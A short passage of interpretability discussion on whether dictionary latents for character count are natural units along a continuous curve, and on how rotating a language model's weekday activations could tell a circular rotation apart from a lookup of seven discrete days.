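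The latents for character count may be natural units even though they lie on a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, and describe them as tiling the curve in a canonical way. On a uniform circle, one could shift all the latents and get an equally good set, but that doesn't work here because latents for higher counts cover wider ranges. The similarity between dictionaries might also come from similar training methods.

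Accepting both descriptions is reasonable as long as they predict the same behaviour, but they can predict different results for a new intervention. If later layers rotate the whole weekday plane, turning an activation by 10 degrees should shift the result by 10 degrees wherever the activation starts. If later layers instead look up seven separate days, the same turn should do almost nothing near the centre of a day's region and a great deal near its edge. The published weekday experiments record the most likely day or the probabilities of the seven days, and neither measure cleanly separates these two predictions. Choosing among seven words creates regions with edges even when everything before that choice is a rotation.
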